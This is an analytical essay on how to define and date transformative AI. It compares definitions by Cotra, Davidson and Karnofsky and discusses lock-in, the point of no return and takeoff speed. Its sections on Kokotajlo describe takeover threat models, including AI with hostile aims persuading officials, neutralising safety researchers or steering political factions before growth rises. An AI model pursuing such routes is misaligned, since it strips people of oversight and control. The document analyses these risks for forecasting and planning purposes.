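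One repair would be to assign a probability to each realistic set of conditions, and to call a system transformative if the sets in which it causes a transition have a total probability above, say, 10%. Regulators might like this rule because they deal with risks and don't usually need certainty. But estimating the probabilities would require forecasting wages, laws and public opinion, which a conditional definition was supposed to avoid.

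People also tend to leave out conditions when they restate a definition. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra described her subject as AI systems "capable of causing" a tenfold acceleration, and did not mention profit in that sentence. A listener could reasonably conclude that an AGI costing $10,000 an hour could cause this acceleration, given enough money, but her written definition excludes that AGI.

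### What AI could readily automate

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a study of how quickly AI might go from significant to overwhelming, estimates something closer to ability, the share of cognitive tasks that AI can "readily" perform. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person does with the brain or could in principle do remotely. For a plumber, inspecting a leak and deciding how to fix it is a cognitive task, but turning the wrench isn't. AI can readily perform a task if doing the engineering and reorganising the work so that AI can take over would be profitable, and if firms that made this a priority could finish within a year.

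The time limit applies to what a determined firm could do, so it excludes delays like the decades that factory owners took to rearrange their buildings around electric motors. But firms still differ in how quickly they could adopt AI. Suppose AI can read X-rays as well as a radiologist. A hospital that stores its scans digitally could start using it in three months, while one that keeps them on film would need two years to convert its archive. The AI can readily do the work only at the first hospital, so a figure for the whole economy depends partly on how well organised its workplaces are.

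To turn a list of tasks into a percentage, Davidson weights each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020. The weight of task T is

w(T) = (total pay people earn while doing T) / (total pay people earn).

Suppose an economy has 100 clerks who earn $20 an hour and spend half their time on email, and 10 lawyers who earn $100 an hour and spend a quarter of their time on it. Email accounts for $1,250 of the $3,000 they earn in an hour, so it makes up 42% of cognitive work measured by pay and 48% measured by time. The gap would be wider if the lawyers wrote no email, and a threshold such as "half of all tasks" could easily fall between two such figures.

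Davidson distinguishes AI that can perform tasks from AI that could fully automate them, which also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does them. If AI can do half of all cognitive tasks but there are only enough chips to run one copy, it could automate almost nothing. His measure of automation therefore accounts for the supply of chips. It mostly leaves out running costs, because he estimated that hardware as powerful as a human brain already rented for about $10 an hour and would get cheaper.

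That seems too quick if Cotra was right about how much computing AI would need. Her central estimate was that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would use about ten times as much computation as the brain. At Davidson's rental price, running it would cost $100 an hour, more than most people earn. If hardware prices halved every two and a half years, the cost would take five years to fall to $25. Better algorithms could shorten that, and algorithms have improved since 2020. Davidson accepts in a footnote that the first AI able to do a job might be very expensive to run. In that case, he says, tracking when automating the work becomes profitable would be more meaningful than tracking when AI can first do it.

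AI can meet his measure without causing a transition. He uses "transformative impact" to mean actually causing one, which he thinks matters more than ability but is harder to forecast because more factors influence it. In his growth model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if the amount of machinery and level of technology stayed the same, so an economy with AI able to do every cognitive task could still have to build more factories before a transition happened.

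| Wording | What it assumes away | What still affects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra: tenfold faster growth if people use the software wherever it is profitable | slow adoption; owners who withhold the AI | wages, taxes, liability, running costs, probably bans |
| Epoch AI: a change like the Industrial Revolution if people deploy it widely | slow adoption; withholding; whether it pays | how widely, for which uses and under which laws |
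| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone: potential for irreversible change in most of life | the need for any particular conditions to hold | which conditions count as realistic |
| Davidson: share of cognitive tasks AI could readily automate | actual adoption; most running costs; effects on the world | the cost and time of reorganising work; chip supply; pay in 2020 |

### The economy that the AI enters

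A definition that asks what AI would do if it were deployed has to specify the economy it would be deployed in. Cotra told Filan that she meant a model that would be transformative "if you dropped it into the world today", which for her report meant about 2020. The year matters because AI arrives in stages, and early systems do work that later ones would otherwise have done.

Suppose an economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions and AI does its share at negligible cost, as in the simple task model. Model A appears in 2030 and can do 80% of the tasks of 2020. Model B appears in 2040 and can do 90%, including everything A can do. By 2040 everyone who could profit from A is using it.

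| | Effect on output in the economy of 2020 | Effect on output in the economy it actually enters |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | multiplies it by 5 | multiplies it by 5 |
| Model B | multiplies it by 10 | multiplies it by 2 |

If a transition means at least a fourfold rise in output, A is transformative on either test. B is transformative in the 2020 economy but not in the 2040 economy, even though it is more capable than A. If A had never existed, B would have qualified easily.

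If progress is gradual enough, there may be no model that qualifies. Suppose a new model appears every three years and each raises output by 26%. After ten models and 30 years, output is ten times higher, but none of the ten comes close to quadrupling the economy it enters. If each model is instead measured against the original economy, every model from the sixth onwards qualifies, because each can also do the work of its predecessors.

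Cotra expected firms to use some partial automation for years before anyone could train a transformative model. In her draft, she guessed that methods very like those of 2020 could automate more than 5% of economically valuable work, or at least make it much more efficient. One of her examples was a telephone helpline. Developers would train a language model on text from the internet, then on transcripts of customer service calls, and improve it with ratings from customers and supervisors. She also mentioned TabNine, a 2019 program that completed lines of code for programmers.

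Automating one task can also increase the amount of AI needed to automate a later one. Davidson points out that if AI takes over email, people may spend the time they save on coding, so replacing them at coding would take more copies of the AI. If 100 people split their time equally between email and coding, AI would have to match the output of 50 full-time coders to replace them at coding. If AI took over their email and they all coded full-time, it would have to match the output of 100, although the coding would be no harder.

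Fixing the baseline at 2020 avoids these problems but creates others over time. Cotra notes that technology has already automated most of the work people did in 1500, which was mostly farming, so farm machinery would have passed a majority test based on that year's tasks long ago. She expects that automating a given share of 2020's labour would reduce the share of people in work by substantially less, because new technology creates new jobs. In 2100, a machine that could do most of the work people did in 2020 might seem ordinary.

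An early baseline can also make AI look weaker. A modern language model introduced into the economy of 1900 would do nothing, because there were no computers to run it. Even in 2020, many firms lacked the records and software a model would need, whereas firms that had used its predecessors for a decade might put a new one to work in weeks. A thorough definition would specify which equipment comes with the AI and which must already be in place.

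The problem comes largely from asking about one model at a time. If we compare the world of 2040 with the same world without any AI of this kind, we attribute the tenfold rise to A and B together, whichever came first. Cotra's definition allows for this because it covers collections of systems as well as single ones, but her forecast mostly does not. She told Filan that several specialised models might together cause the change before anyone could train one model that would do it alone, so transformative AI might come sooner than her forecasting model predicted.

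### A key and its lock

Conditional definitions treat being transformative as a disposition, meaning a property that something has because of what it would do in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Many philosophers have held that dispositions are intrinsic, so that two exact duplicates must share them. Jennifer McKitrick argued in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) that some are extrinsic. One of her examples is a key that loses its power to open a particular door when the owner changes the lock, although the key itself has not changed. She also counts weight and vulnerability as extrinsic dispositions. An object weighs less on the Moon than on Earth, and a city becomes less vulnerable when someone builds defences round it.

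On Cotra's wording, being transformative is also extrinsic, meaning that it depends partly on things outside the software. The same software could qualify one year and fail the next because a government had cut payroll taxes, just as a key can stop working because a locksmith changed the lock. "Transformative" is therefore not simply a measure of how advanced the software is.

The key has both an intrinsic power and an extrinsic one. Its shape alone still enables it to open any lock with a certain arrangement of pins. One could object that the key therefore never lost anything important, but McKitrick considers objections of this sort and denies that an underlying intrinsic power rules out an extrinsic one. For AI, the equivalent of the key's shape is the set of tasks that the software can do with a given amount of computation.

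Choosing a baseline year has a similar effect. If the baseline is the economy of 2020, with that year's wages, laws and chips, then whether a model would have been transformative depends only on the model. With the current economy as the baseline, the answer can change whenever the economy does. Researchers who compare models built ten years apart need a fixed baseline. A finance minister needs the current one, because a model that would have transformed the economy of 2020 might not transform today's.

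The analogy also helps to sort obstacles. An AI that its owner keeps off the market could still have the effect that Cotra's definition requires, just as a key in a drawer can still open the door. A temporary ban on AI seems more like a bolt on the inside of the door, which doesn't affect whether the key turns in the lock, since everyone would expect the AI to have its effect once the ban ended. Customers' settled preference for human nurses is more like part of the lock, because it helps determine what an AI would have to be able to do. Permanent laws fall somewhere between, and whoever writes the definition has to decide how to treat them.

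One AI system might transform any economy that had electricity and computers, while another might do so only where wages were high and the law was permissive. Under Cotra's test, both systems get the same label if the actual economy suits them. Giving the range of wages, prices and laws under which each would cause a transition would be more informative. A forecaster could then judge separately how likely the world was to fall within that range.

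### Automating science without stating the speed

A definition could describe only the AI itself and not the transition it causes. AGI would be the obvious term to use, but people use it loosely. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, about a panel on which people expected AI within five years that could do everything the best human experts can do, yet thought it would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When she questioned some of them about the tension, they backed off, asked what AGI really meant and suggested that it more or less existed already.

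PASTA, Karnofsky's term for AI that can automate the human work needed to speed up science and technology, is a narrower concept. He introduced it in the essays collected in Cold Takes' *Most Important Century*. There he presents explosive growth as something such AI could cause, which makes the effect on the world a prediction about PASTA rather than part of its definition.

Vinding objected that PASTA's definition does not state how large the speed-up has to be. Research could become 2% faster or fifty times faster, and only the larger increase would transform the world. This omission matters because an AI's abilities alone don't determine how much it speeds up research. Suppose the world has 10 million human researchers, and enough chips to run another 10 million virtual ones if AI uses computation as efficiently as the brain. An AI that could do everything a scientist does but needed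 ten times as much computation could run only a million copies on those chips, adding 10% to the research workforce. If it needed a tenth as much, it could run 100 million copies, and the workforce would be eleven times as large as it is now. The definition does not distinguish between these two systems, because they have the same abilities.

Even a very large number of copies might not speed up research proportionally, since developing a drug, for example, involves waiting to see how patients respond. It is unclear whether PASTA has to shorten that wait too, since waiting is not really a human activity.

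The definition could include a number, for example by requiring that AI be able to do in one year the research that people would have done in ten. It would then also have to specify how many chips the AI may use, whether laboratories have enough equipment, and whether regulators still require long trials. These are background conditions again, but there are fewer to state because they concern research and not the whole economy.

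Karnofsky replied to Vinding that he had seen no better way of pointing at what he meant by transformative AI. That also seems the best defence of PASTA. He needed only a rough pointer to argue that the world might change radically within decades. In a later essay, he called Cotra's method the most informative forecast of transformative AI he had found, although her definition, unlike his, depends on growth and profit.

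Borrowing Cotra's forecast is reasonable because her numbers hardly depend on her definition. Epoch AI suspects that she would have used the same comparisons with the brain and with evolution for somewhat different definitions. Her model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. When she released the report in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the inputs were uncertain. The percentages estimate the chance that someone could afford to train a sufficiently large model by each date. To predict when science would speed up tenfold, one would also have to estimate how many copies of the model the available chips could run and how much of the research would still have to wait for experiments.

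## Which date counts as the arrival of transformative AI

Cotra's percentages concern the year when someone could afford to train a transformative model. Other forecasters mean the year when a developer finishes one, or the year when its effects show up in world output. These events could be decades apart, so "transformative AI by 2040" may be true of one and false of another, even if forecasters agree on how large the transition has to be and what it means for AI to cause it.

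### One timeline with six possible dates

Suppose that in 2031 the richest AI developer could pay for the computation needed to train a transformative model. The developer lacks some of the data, so it finishes training in 2034. Government tests take two years, and the developer starts selling access in 2036. By 2041 several rivals have similar models, and so many firms and laboratories rely on them that no likely war or ban would prevent a transition. World economic growth passes 20% a year in 2048. By 2060 most historians name AI as the main cause.

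| Event | Year | Who could recognise it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| A developer can afford the training | 2031 | anyone who knew how much computation the model would need |
| The developer finishes the model | 2034 | the developer, after testing it |
| Customers start using it | 2036 | everyone |
| The transition is locked in | 2041 | perhaps nobody |
| World growth passes 20% a year | 2048 | statisticians, a year or so later |
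| Historians credit AI | 2060 | anyone who reads them |

Growth speeds up seventeen years after training becomes affordable. A prediction of transformative AI by 2035 would be right if either of the first two events counted as its arrival, and wrong if any of the other four did.

Cotra's written definition points to 2034, because it assumes that people use the software wherever it is profitable, so the date doesn't depend on actual sales. Definition 1 is harder to date, since the AI has existed since 2034 but the transition it causes becomes visible only in 2048. Muehlhauser's note for Open Philanthropy restates Karnofsky's forecast as a chance that transformative AI will be "developed" by 2036, which suggests the date when someone finishes the system. Events often get their descriptions later, as with the Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618 but could not have been called that until 1648.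 But if a forecast used the date when the system was finished, nobody could score it until long after that date.

The events could also come in a different order. Several specialised models might cause a transition before anyone could afford a single model capable of it. A transition might become inevitable before the first sale, if a dozen developers had the method and all intended to use it.

### Affordable, finished and widely used

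Cotra told Filan that she used the date when the computation for training becomes affordable as a stand-in for arrival because it is concrete enough to have a median. She thought transformative AI could arrive later, since a developer with enough money might still lack the data or simulated environments for training. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of her report, nevertheless introduces the report as an attempt to answer when transformative AI will be "developed", so a reader could easily mistake her dates for completion dates.

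For forecasts made far ahead, the difference may not matter much. Cotra's estimates of the computation required span about 22 orders of magnitude, and she expected the errors from using a stand-in to be smaller than that. Much of the spread comes from the effective horizon length, her term for roughly how long the model must work to get one useful piece of feedback. In her draft, she considered anything from one second to several years plausible. The computation required is proportional to this length, and a year has about 32 million seconds, so it can change the estimate by a factor of tens of millions.

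If hardware prices halve every two and a half years and the developer's budget stays fixed, each tenfold increase in the computation required means training becomes affordable 8.3 years later. The three versions of Cotra's central approach range from 10^31 to 10^38 arithmetic operations, and prices would have to fall for 58 years to cover that gap. Bigger budgets and better algorithms would shorten this considerably, but it would still be much longer than the three years between affordable training and a finished model in the example. Once developers know roughly how much computation they need, most of that uncertainty disappears and the choice between the dates matters more.

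Even the completion date can be hard for outsiders to identify. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which revises a forecasting model called the AI Futures Model, describes a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The company doesn't have to fire anyone, so it could reach the milestone without any visible change. The original model inferred the date from the length of coding tasks AI can complete, which the research group METR measures by how long the tasks would take a person. The update calls this method seriously weak, partly because it is unclear what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.

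AI may come into wide use long after it is developed. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blog post, defines a "diffusion gap" between when AI *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it *does* half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. These are one writer's guesses, but they suggest that forecasters who agree about AI research could give dates a decade apart if one counts transformative AI as arriving when it can do the work and the other when it is widely used.

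### What locked in means

Open Philanthropy's forecast allows the transition to happen after the forecast date. In a footnote, Muehlhauser explains that he means there is a decent chance that developments in AI will have more or less "locked in" effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution within the next few decades, though the effects themselves might not have occurred by then. He compares this with the Industrial Revolution, whose eventual impact "may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810", although most of it had yet to happen.

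The comparison with 1810 makes the forecast much easier to satisfy. Most of the rise in world income came after 1850, so a forecaster looking for a change in incomes might have had to wait another half-century or more after 1810. Muehlhauser offers 1810 as an illustration without arguing for it, and his "may" and "essentially" allow for a different year.

One could make the idea more exact with probabilities. Let p(t) be the probability, given everything that has happened by year t, that a large enough transition will eventually follow. The transition is locked in at the first t for which

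p(t) ≥ q,

where q is a high threshold such as 95%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p was 50% in 1760, 80% in 1785 and 95% in 1810. A threshold of 95% then gives 1810, but a threshold of 80% gives 1785. At 99%, lock-in might not have come until the railways.

Estimating the probability is harder than choosing the threshold. A historian today knows that the transition happened, so to estimate p(1810) she has to set that knowledge aside and imagine what could have prevented it. Napoleon might have conquered Britain, Parliament might have sided with the workers who broke machines, or an asteroid might have ended industry in 1811. No transition could survive every possible disruption, so a definition of "locked in" has to list the ones it must survive.

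Thomas Malthus had argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply, so a careful reader in 1810 had good reason to expect that extra people would absorb any gain in income. Someone reasoning well from the evidence of the time might have put the chance of lasting growth quite low, while a modern historian looking back at 1810 puts it at 95%.

To identify lock-in as it happens, people could ask forecasters how likely a transition would be under particular disruptions. In the example, forecasters in 2036 might consider a transition unlikely if the only company with the model closed. By 2041 rivals have the same ability, and forecasters might put the chance at 95% even if the largest developer closed or its home country banned the technology. Some of the evidence is factual, such as how many developers can build the system and whether they have published their methods. But nobody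 could check the percentages for decades, and a forecaster who was wrong might never find out, because a transition in 2048 wouldn't prove that it was unavoidable in 2041.

Lock-in can also come too early to be a sensible arrival date. If a transition became unavoidable once people had electronic computers, lock-in would date the arrival of transformative AI to about 1950. Muehlhauser avoids this by specifying that developments in AI must lock in the effects, though AI research has a long history too. It seems best to require that the AI that will cause the transition already exists.

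### Credit in retrospect

The scientist clause in Karnofsky's Definition 2 is even harder to apply at the time, because it depends on a technology that "ultimately becomes widely credited" with driving a transition. In the example, nobody could confirm before 2060 that the model finished in 2034 had met the clause.

Karnofsky nevertheless wanted Definition 2 to help a person judge whether transformative AI had been developed at a given point in the future. He added "by their own judgment", which perhaps reconciles this aim with a clause that depends on later opinion. A person in 2036 can judge that the AI has the required abilities and predict that its inventions will get the credit. That prediction could be wrong, so they may have to revise their answer later. The jobs clause doesn't require waiting, because anyone with access to an AI system can test it on the tasks of 2016 and add up the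 cost.

### The point of no return

Someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe may care less about when AI changes the world than about how long there is left to act. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* begins with career planning. If AI will take control of the world in ten years, but nobody can change the outcome after the first five, then a career that takes eight years to become useful takes too long, even though it would become useful before the takeover. Kokotajlo therefore plans around the point of no return, which he defines as the time when people working to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly.

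He gives three examples in which that time comes before AI has any political control. In the first, a developer has a superhuman AGI that it keeps contained because nobody knows how to make its aims match people's. Other developers will soon build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. In the second, there is no AGI, but weak, narrow systems are spreading through the economy and improving faster than the methods for making them safe. They earn so much money that politicians will not slow them down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but people have used it to make politics so tribal that no one can get governments to take the risk seriously.

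Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making the same point about existential risks in general. The effects of climate change are long delayed, so the useful date is the last one on which people can still act. Kokotajlo also accepts that people could lose influence gradually over several years, and that this may have already begun.

The date of the point of no return therefore depends on whose influence one means. A small research group might lose its influence when ministers stop answering its letters, while the ministers could keep the power to close data centres for years afterwards. Kokotajlo defined the term for people already working on AI risk, and it makes reasonable sense for them. A forecaster cannot say when the point of no return will come without naming a group and what it could do.

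The point at which a transition becomes certain also differs from lock-in, the point after which people can no longer influence how it goes. Industrialisation may have been unavoidable by 1810, but British voters and politicians still had much to decide about factory hours and child labour. Lock-in could also come first, for example if persuasion tools ruined any chance of sensible AI policy while it was still unclear whether AI would transform the economy.

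### How control could be lost before growth rises

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that AI might well bring about the point of no return before world growth rose noticeably (to roughly 9% a year or more). He criticised Cotra's definition but thought it much better than dating transformative AI to the first year in which world output doubles. He was also answering people who told him that transformative AI must be more than five years away because otherwise AI would already be adding to growth.

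His argument starts from the claim that faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI's abilities. Each requires certain abilities, and each follows them after some delay:

year of faster growth = year when AI can raise growth + delay

year of no return = year when AI can cause the loss of control + delay

The year growth rises and the year of the point of no return will be close together only if the AI abilities behind them arrive at about the same time and take effect after similar delays, or if the differences cancel. Kokotajlo thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that the years will be close. In the example, the model that can raise growth exists in 2034, and growth rises 14 years later, in 2048. Suppose a more capable model, finished in 2037, needs only two years to win over the officials who could restrain it. The point of no return then comes in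 2039, nine years before growth rises, even though the economically useful model came first.

Kokotajlo gave several reasons to expect something like this. The skills needed to win in politics or war might be easier to develop than those needed to speed up a whole economy, and AI researchers have often been wrong about which skills would prove hard. AI also has to be cheaper than people to replace them in most jobs, but one very clever system could guide a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day. A large government could easily afford the $365 million a year.

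Economic change may also take longer than a political takeover. Companies have to design and test products, build factories and compete with established firms. Hernán Cortés, by contrast, conquered Mexico in about two years. Kokotajlo thinks AI with hostile aims could take over without conquering anyone, because neutralising its opponents, a small group of researchers when he wrote, might be enough. If the method meant to make the AI safe had failed, the AI could support the many respected people who already believed it had worked.

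Some of his scenarios involve no hostile AI. For example, a company or government that dismissed the risks might use AI to win the argument against its critics. Hoarding by rival superpowers might keep growth low. He also observed that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none could make the world economy grow much faster.

Kokotajlo argued that having so many scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen. Five independent scenarios with a 10% chance each would give a 41% chance of at least one. But his scenarios overlap, and several assume that economic uses spread slowly. If that is wrong, most of them become less likely together.

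The argument works well against using observed growth as a warning sign. It is weaker against Cotra's definition, which disregards slow adoption and hoarding, so the AI would count as transformative in 2034. The argument still applies to systems that are dangerous before they are profitable, such as the million-dollar-a-day adviser.

### European conquest before industrial growth

Kokotajlo used the European empires as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans and held ports along the coasts of Africa and Asia. On the chart he used, world output in 1700 still seemed to be on the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He thought that in the year 1000 it was unclear whether Western cultures, Eastern cultures or neither would dominate the world, but that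 by 1700 the outcome was fairly clear and people outside Europe could do little to change it.

The precedent is weaker than it looks on that chart. In a discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter listed world growth rates, apparently for population, which is often used as a rough guide to output before industrialisation. The rates were 0.09% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.18% between 1500 and 1700, and 0.41% between 1700 and 1820, and the commenter concluded that things were "generally blowing up by 1700AD". On these figures, growth was twice as fast during the two centuries of conquest that Kokotajlo describes as in the five centuries before. Europeans also took most of India and the African interior after 1700.

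Growth would still have given no useful warning. At 0.18% a year, an economy takes about 385 years to double, so nobody in Mexico or Manila could have noticed the acceleration, let alone responded in time. National figures might give a better warning. Someone replying to the comment agreed that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure than world output, because growth would probably rise there first.

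Kokotajlo himself warned against relying heavily on the analogy. European ships and guns also differed from AI in a way that matters here, since a navy could seize a port without having technology that could do most of the world's work.

### Objections and replies

In the version of the essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, Kokotajlo answered the objection that any measure will track the point of no return imperfectly, and that world output is at least concrete and easy to measure. He replied that a vague definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong one, and that better measures could be found. This is fair advice for someone planning a career, but it doesn't help two people settle a bet, because they could argue indefinitely about whether the point of no return had passed.

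Another objection was that AI would probably have major commercial uses before the point of no return, so a lack of them was some evidence that this point was not near. The objector suggested tracking the value of AI companies instead of world output, and Kokotajlo agreed that the market value of leading AI projects was a significantly better measure. Investors pay for profits they expect years ahead, so share prices could rise long before economic growth does. But share prices could also rise because investors were wrong, and they would provide little evidence about a secret government project.

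The last objection was that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a loss of control, so growth should accelerate somewhat first. Kokotajlo answered that raising world growth would require automating an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30%, and that by then AI might well be able to cause a point of no return.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on how many abilities a loss of control requires. Suppose there are 100 tasks and AI masters them in random order. If mastering one particular pair of tasks is enough for a loss of control, the chance that AI has mastered both by the time it can do 30 tasks is about 9%. If there are ten separate pairs, any of which is enough, the chance rises to about 60%. If each of these ten routes to a loss of control requires three tasks instead of two, the chance falls to about 22%. Real abilities do not arrive in random order, but the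 calculation illustrates why Kokotajlo's case is stronger if there are many routes and weaker if each route requires many abilities.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on the Alignment Forum, added evidence in Kokotajlo's favour. He quoted a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who explain that a new general-purpose technology can at first reduce output and productivity while firms pay to reorganise. Someone watching for faster growth might then see slower growth just as AI was becoming powerful.

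He still stood by the essay when he reviewed it about a year later, and he put its conclusion more strongly. In 2020 he had labelled the essay a strong opinion, lightly held, and called it reasonably likely that the point of no return would come before growth rose. In the review he wrote that it "probably" would, and that most of the risk from AI lay in such scenarios.

By Kokotajlo's account, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose growth-based measure of AI progress the essay also criticises, still expected growth to rise first. Christiano thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so firms could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions appeared. In the example, this would shorten the 14-year delay. If growth rose three years after the developer finished the model, that would be in 2037, two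 years before the point of no return. Christiano also objected to the historical precedent. Kokotajlo took that objection seriously and found the examples of short product cycles helpful, but he did not change his mind. He said he wished more people would argue the other side.

They disagree largely about adoption lags, which nobody can measure for AI that does not yet exist. Many past technologies spread slowly, but AI able to do the work of engineers might speed up its own adoption. Kokotajlo's more modest conclusion, that growth and the point of no return could come years apart and in either order, seems well supported. His prediction that the point of no return will probably come first is much less certain.

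### Which date to use

The point of no return is the date that matters for people trying to reduce the risk, though other dates are more useful for other purposes. It is not really a candidate for the date transformative AI arrives, because AI could transform the world without it if people kept control and the transition went well, and persuasion tools could bring it about without transforming anything else.

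| Purpose | Most useful date | Year in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting from trends in computing | a developer can afford the training | 2031 |
| Testing a system or guarding it against theft | the developer finishes it | 2034 |
| Preparing workers and public services | customers start using it, and then wide use | 2036 onwards |
| Choosing work to reduce the risk from AI | the point of no return | 2039 |
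| Trying to prevent the transition altogether | lock-in | 2041 |
| Settling a bet or measuring the economic effect | growth passes a stated threshold | 2048 |

Cotra's purpose was closest to the fourth row. She told Filan that Open Philanthropy most needed to know whether transformative AI within 10 to 20 years was plausible, with a probability in the tens of percent. If so, the organisation could fund specific projects, since it might already know which institutions would build the AI and what kind of system they would use. If transformative AI were 40 to 80 years away, she thought slower work would look better, such as reaching high-school students, influencing political parties, or talking to people whose children might become AI researchers.

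In the example, a funder who started a 15-year education programme in 2030 would see results in 2045, three years before growth rises but six years after the point of no return. A funder planning around the growth date would wrongly conclude that the programme was just in time.

Nobody can observe the point of no return directly, so a government would need to act on something it can see. The date when a developer can first afford the training is a reasonable candidate because computing prices and developers' budgets are fairly easy to estimate. In the example, a rule that took effect on that date would leave eight years before the point of no return, while a rule triggered by 20% growth would take effect nine years after it.

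## How the speed and order of transitions affect the definition

Two transitions can start in the same year and lead to much the same world, even if one takes 10 years and the other takes 150. Karnofsky's 2016 definition treats them alike because it doesn't specify how fast the transition must be. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 Stanford white paper by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, describes his definition as involving a much faster transition, which makes it about speed as well as scale. On that reading, the slower transition might not count.

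### Whether a transition has to be fast

The white paper compares AI with two revolutions that took very different lengths of time. Farming spread over thousands of years, so almost any change AI brings would be faster. The industrial revolution lasted about 80 years by Vinding's dates, or about 240 by Muehlhauser's, which include all the gains up to 2000. An AI transition of 60 years would be much shorter than 240 years but only a little shorter than 80. One of the white paper's benchmarks, output growth of at least 30% a year, would set a speed threshold for economic change but not for a change in who holds power.

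A source can also predict speed without making it part of the definition. Project Liberty Institute's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”* (2025), a press release for a collection of essays, predicts change comparable to the Industrial Revolution "but with far greater speed and scope". If the change turned out to be slow, this prediction would be wrong, but the AI could still be transformative. Under the white paper's wording, AI that caused a slow change would not count as transformative.

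Wladawsky-Berger reports that the same economists' 2025 paper sets a threshold of productivity growth at least three to five times the historical average. This threshold depends only on speed. Suppose the historical average is 1% a year and an AI system gives the economy a one-time productivity gain of 30%. The AI would meet the threshold if the gain arrived over five years, because productivity would grow by about 6.4% a year, but not if it arrived over 30 years, when growth would be about 1.9% a year. In either case, the 30% gain is far smaller than that of the industrial revolution, so a test of speed also needs a minimum size or duration.

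The best reason to care about speed is that people need time to adjust. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone worry that if AI spread much faster than earlier general-purpose technologies, entrepreneurs might not find new uses for workers in time. Suppose AI eliminates a third of a country's jobs. If people work for 40 years, about 2.5% of them retire each year. If the jobs disappear over 15 years, employers could in principle cut them without dismissing anyone, although young people would need other kinds of work. If they disappear over five years, only 12.5% of workers retire in that time, and about a fifth of the workforce has to find something else to do. A government would want to know which to expect, but the economy ends up with the same jobs either way.

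### Growth of 1% a year for 150 years

Vinding supported his objection to growth tests with an example of very slow change, in which the economy grows by 1% a year for 150 years and output multiplies by about 4.4. That is more than the threefold rise between 1760 and 1840 but low by recent standards, since growth at the twentieth-century average of 2.8% would multiply output by about 63 over 150 years. Vinding thought such a world could still contain the AI outcomes that worry people most, such as a gradual drift in values that eventually becomes permanent.

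Suppose governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems over those 150 years, until no election or protest can change how the systems rule. Definition 1 covers this case if a change in who holds power can be large enough to count. The growth tests certainly exclude it, and the white paper's wording probably does too, because 150 years is longer than the industrial revolution lasted by the usual dates.

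Karnofsky replied that he liked the definition in Cotra's draft report, where Cotra accepts in a footnote that AI could be transformative without changing growth in the way the definition describes. The tenfold speedup then illustrates how large the change must be, and a different change of similar importance would also qualify. This answer is reasonable, but a forecaster who relies on it can no longer settle a bet by looking up growth figures.

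A slow transition is also harder to attribute to AI. Over 150 years there would be wars, new religions and many other inventions, and a historian would have to judge whether the world could have reached the same state without AI. But this is a problem of evidence. AI that ended self-government slowly would have changed the world as much as AI that did so in a decade, so it seems better to leave speed out of the test for transformative AI and state it separately.

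### How fast abilities rise and how fast their effects follow

Anyone who includes speed in the definition has to say what must be fast. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact on the world grows. He mainly measures capability improvement by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He describes the speed of impact as the time between a significant impact, such as adding about $5 trillion a year to world output, and a transformative one.

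In 2023 Davidson predicted that the first of these periods would last about three years. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post, points out that people had called this kind of forecast "slow takeoff" because progress would be continuous, with no sudden jump. The post compares such progress to skiing down Mount Everest, which is continuous but still fast and terrifying.

AI's impact could grow more slowly than its capabilities if regulations and other obstacles took decades to clear. It could also grow faster than its capabilities if adoption lags shortened as AI improved. The dates in the example below are invented.

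| | Year AI can do the work | Adoption lag | Year of the economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks | 2030 | 10 years | 2040 |
| AI that can do all of them | 2036 | 5 years | 2041 |

The second level of capability arrives six years after the first, but its economic effects come only one year after those of the first, because the lag between capability and effect falls by five years. If the second lag were three years, the better AI would take effect in 2039, before the worse one, and many firms would presumably skip the earlier system.

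Lags may be shorter with more capable AI. If AI can do only a fifth of a job, a firm must divide the work between people and machines, whereas an AI that can do the whole job could take instructions much as a new employee does. But lags may have a minimum. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2025) summarises a conference volume chapter in which Ben Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even if AI intelligence were unlimited. If those steps took at least eight years, the second effect in the example would come in 2044, four years after the first.

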